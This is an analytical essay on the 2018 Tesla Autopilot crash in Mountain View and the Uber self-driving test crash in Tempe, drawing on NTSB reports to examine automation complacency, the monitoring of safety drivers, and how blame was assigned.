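On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, switched on. The car left its lane, entered the paved area between the main road and an exit, and hit a crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died of his injuries.

In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause as two failures: that Autopilot steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that the driver did not respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the automation. The NTSB added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement had made complacency easier. The injuries were worse because the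 state authorities had not repaired a crash cushion wrecked in an earlier crash.

Unlike the drivers on the Volvo track, Huang was probably not looking at the road. Distraction also kills people in ordinary cars, but a driver who is steering by hand gets constant reminders to look up because the car soon drifts. Autopilot allowed Huang to look away for longer and then made the steering error itself. Better monitoring, a better steering system or a working crash cushion might have saved him. Bainbridge's account explains why he wasn't ready to take over, but not why Autopilot made the error.

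At its hearing in 2020, the NTSB repeated earlier recommendations that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and check drivers' attention more effectively. The board expected more misuse and crashes without such safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. Fortune (2020) reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also called on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to make sure companies corrected such problems. Sumwalt also criticised Apple for having no policy on distracted driving.

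### What the crash records can tell

Since June 2021, an NHTSA order, revised in March 2025, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation at Level 2 or above. These public records now contain thousands of Level 2 crashes, according to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

That total can't show whether partial automation makes driving more or less safe. A fair comparison would need the distance people drove with the system on, and the crash rate of similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road. People tend to use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a low crash rate would not prove that the automation helped.

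There is even less evidence for Level 3. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 reported crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 for NHTSA. Only four involved Level 3 vehicles, all prototypes. The claim that private owners can take over safely at Level 3 therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Should the car depend on the driver?

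Driver monitoring is the most modest remedy. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could detect someone playing a game, but it would not have flagged the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track, because they were watching the road. Sun and colleagues likewise regard hands on the wheel and eyes on the road as weak signs that a takeover will be safe.

*Adaptive automation* describes two opposite ways to deal with an inattentive driver. The car can drive and hand control back when the driver looks away, or the person can drive while automation stands by to help. Merat and colleagues tested the first approach in the drive where looking away switched the automation off. By the third time it switched off, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. But this method gives people control when they are least ready for it, and their attention stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.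 Having the person drive avoids this problem and keeps skill and working storage fresh, but it gives up most of the convenience that people buy automation for.

Shared control keeps both the driver and the computer involved. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on its driver or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and the car assists. Sun and colleagues want the car to keep helping for the first few seconds after a takeover. Their computer model uses a driver's steering and pedal use to estimate how accurately the driver is judging distances, how strongly they react to fast-approaching objects and how delayed their actions are. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than a version that did not adapt to the driver. No one has yet shown that a car acting on those predictions would prevent crashes. Such a car would also have to overrule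 its driver at times, which raises Bainbridge's question of whose judgement should prevail.

A third option is for the car to stop by itself. UN Regulation 157 sets international rules for cars that keep their lane without supervision. Pipkorn explains that under this regulation, the car must stop safely if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. This comes close to Bainbridge's rule that failures unfolding within seconds need an automatic response. The automatic stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not one who takes the wheel and steers badly, and it doesn't help if the car hasn't detected the problem.

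Taking back control in time is easier at low speed. With the firm braking in the earlier example, a car stops in 23 metres from 60 km/h, compared with 109 metres from 130 km/h. Pipkorn notes that Mercedes-Benz promised its customers a low-speed Level 3 system for the first half of 2022.

The most radical solution is to remove the driver's role, as Waymo does with its driverless taxis. Nobody inside has to take over, so slow reactions and faded skill no longer matter, but the car must handle every failure or stop safely. Espeland analysed US crash reports for passenger-sized vehicles and found that the share of crashes with no safety driver on board rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in 2025. Espeland links the increase in driverless crashes to the greater distance such cars travel and draws no conclusion about their safety.

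People can still make mistakes in a car without a driver. Espeland quotes two reports in which a passenger getting in or out of a stationary automated car opened a door into passing traffic.

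## Why did the safety driver miss the pedestrian in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. Experimental software installed by Uber's self-driving division was doing all the driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash.

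### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and finally bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
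| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect them.

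By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It expected the safety driver to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly places the alert at the start of the delay. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision altogether.

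The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also tested the standard car on a closed course and found that it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

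### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB calculated that the car, braking from 44 mph at 0.92 g, would take 2.1 seconds to stop. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds for a driver to notice her and start braking. But the car was then finishing a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who first noticed her there would have had just under two seconds to start braking. The NTSB therefore estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

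This calculation is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. At 0.92 g, the car stops in about 70 feet. It entered the straight 243 feet from the point of impact, so a driver could have travelled another 173 feet, which takes about 2.7 seconds, before braking fully. That is almost the same as the average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found, so a typical driver might only just have stopped. But a driver who was already watching should be quicker than one returning from another task, and Volvo's simulations suggest that braking later than this would probably still have let Herzberg walk clear.

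It is unclear when a driver would have seen Herzberg, the pedestrian. She is visible on the car's video for only about two seconds, but Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney who reviewed the case, concluded that the video probably did not show events accurately. NTSB investigators also found the street much brighter at night than it looked on film. From 637 feet away, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

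In *Death By Uber 4*, a detailed critique of the investigation, Marc Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian too. That is plausible, but Vasquez looked up only about a second before the crash.

### What Uber asked of its safety drivers

Uber required safety drivers to monitor the road and the software, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. A second employee in the passenger seat had done the recording until autumn 2017, about five months before the crash. Uber removed that person, saying that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB objected that the driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or remind her of her job.

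Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

The safety driver's Hulu account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Sperling (2018) reported in Fortune that police who watched footage from inside the car noted that she appeared to "react and show a smirk or laugh" while looking down.

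Vasquez disputed accounts of what she had been looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If that is true, Uber's messages helped distract her. But she had told investigators that the company phone was on the passenger seat and her own was in her purse.

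Uber could have discovered the problem earlier, because a camera filmed its safety drivers. Managers seldom reviewed the footage unless someone reported a possible violation, but they still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine. Catching that many despite the limited checks suggests that Vasquez was not unusual, though it doesn't show how common such violations were. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at footage of her before the crash.

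### Why had she stopped watching?

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited experiments on simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and studies of accidents. In this research, people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed, and less complacent when their task was simple. One reason may be that people who repeatedly check a machine and find nothing wrong learn that checking is seldom worth the effort. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

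The experiments don't match Vasquez's situation exactly. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, researchers assigned the competing tasks, whereas the television show was Vasquez's own choice. Green cites closer evidence from Large, Burnett and colleagues, who found that people supervising an automated car spent more and more time on other activities as they came to trust it.

Uber had assigned Vasquez the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge called humanly impossible. It had also switched off an automatic response to a failure that unfolded within seconds. By Bainbridge's rule, Uber should have replaced that response with a reliable one or kept the car off the road.

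Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention explains much less. Vasquez seemed to be looking at something in the console before she reached a public road, and her longest look down came only about 15 minutes later. A decline in attention over time can't explain that, because she apparently wasn't paying much attention to begin with. The length of the drive is a weaker objection. The NTSB says the software had been driving for about 19 minutes, which is well within the limit, but this counts only from the last time Vasquez switched it back on. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, with the software doing nearly all the driving.

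Complacency built up over 73 earlier runs could explain why Vasquez missed the pedestrian, which would fit Bainbridge's account. Footage of those runs would be the best test. Complacency would be a good explanation if she had watched the road carefully at first and gradually stopped, but if she had streamed shows from her first week alone in the car, her behavior would look more like rule-breaking that nobody checked. The NTSB report doesn't compare her behavior across those runs.

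Lost skill is not a plausible explanation. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, and found no sign of fatigue. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the software was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm even though she often looked down during the trip. But the car could not warn her about Herzberg until the software recognised the danger.

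### Who was to blame?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had also been complacent when it removed the second employee because everything was going so well.

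Green accepts nearly all of the board's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. He argues that if a job predictably leads to complacency, the cause lies with those who designed the job. He suspects that the NTSB uses "probable cause" for whatever happened last and "contributing factor" for anything earlier. In his view, both Uber and Herzberg had far more time than Vasquez to prevent the crash.

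Some of his defence of Vasquez goes too far. He treats the car as Level 3 and says she could expect a timely takeover request, but Uber's rules required her to watch constantly, as the driver of a Level 2 car must. He also calls her behaviour inevitable. The research he cites supports the claim that a supervisor's attention will lapse, but it doesn't show that a paid supervisor will inevitably turn on a television show.

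Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, offers a broader explanation of why blame falls on people like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system, even one with little control over the system, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447.

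Elish thinks the human operator is most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts Tempe with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time those accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Within days of the Tempe crash, television stations were showing footage of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

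Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked at any time and would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road. Elish was writing before the final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the tablet. The idea also covers people who escape blame despite having as much control as the operator, or more, and the prosecutions fit that part better.

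In March 2019, Polk decided that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without giving detailed reasons. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. The case then went back to those prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

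According to NHPR, the safety driver's lawyer told the court that after Uber put the driver in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when", while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Uber was never prosecuted, unlike Air France and Airbus, which a French court convicted in 2026.

Other researchers have tried not to blame a single culprit. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and methods for collision analysis*, compared several ways of analysing the crash and recommended AcciMap, a diagram of the events and decisions that led to an accident, including those of companies and regulators. Stanton, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, uses AcciMap to identify wider influences without which the collision would not have happened. This is more useful for preventing crashes than for assigning blame, because a cause can be necessary without being anyone's fault.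 Similarly, the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but addressed all its recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state vehicle authorities.

### Supervising the supervisors

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second employee back in the car and limited each person to four hours at the wheel per shift. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

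Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

The camera would probably have exposed Vasquez's habit on her first lap that night. Emergency braking can also protect people from drivers who watch the road but fail to act, like those on Volvo's test track. It is closer than the camera is to what Bainbridge recommended for fast failures.

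Other companies did not have to follow Uber's example. In late 2019, Arizona still had no special requirements for testing with a person in the car. Pennsylvania asked for a second employee or extra driver training for tests above 25 mph, but its permits were voluntary. The NTSB wanted the federal regulator, NHTSA, to require a safety plan from every company testing on public roads and to check that the plan included adequate monitoring of safety drivers. Such monitoring does not apply to cars without a safety driver, and by 2025 those cars accounted for most of the crashes in Espeland's analysis.
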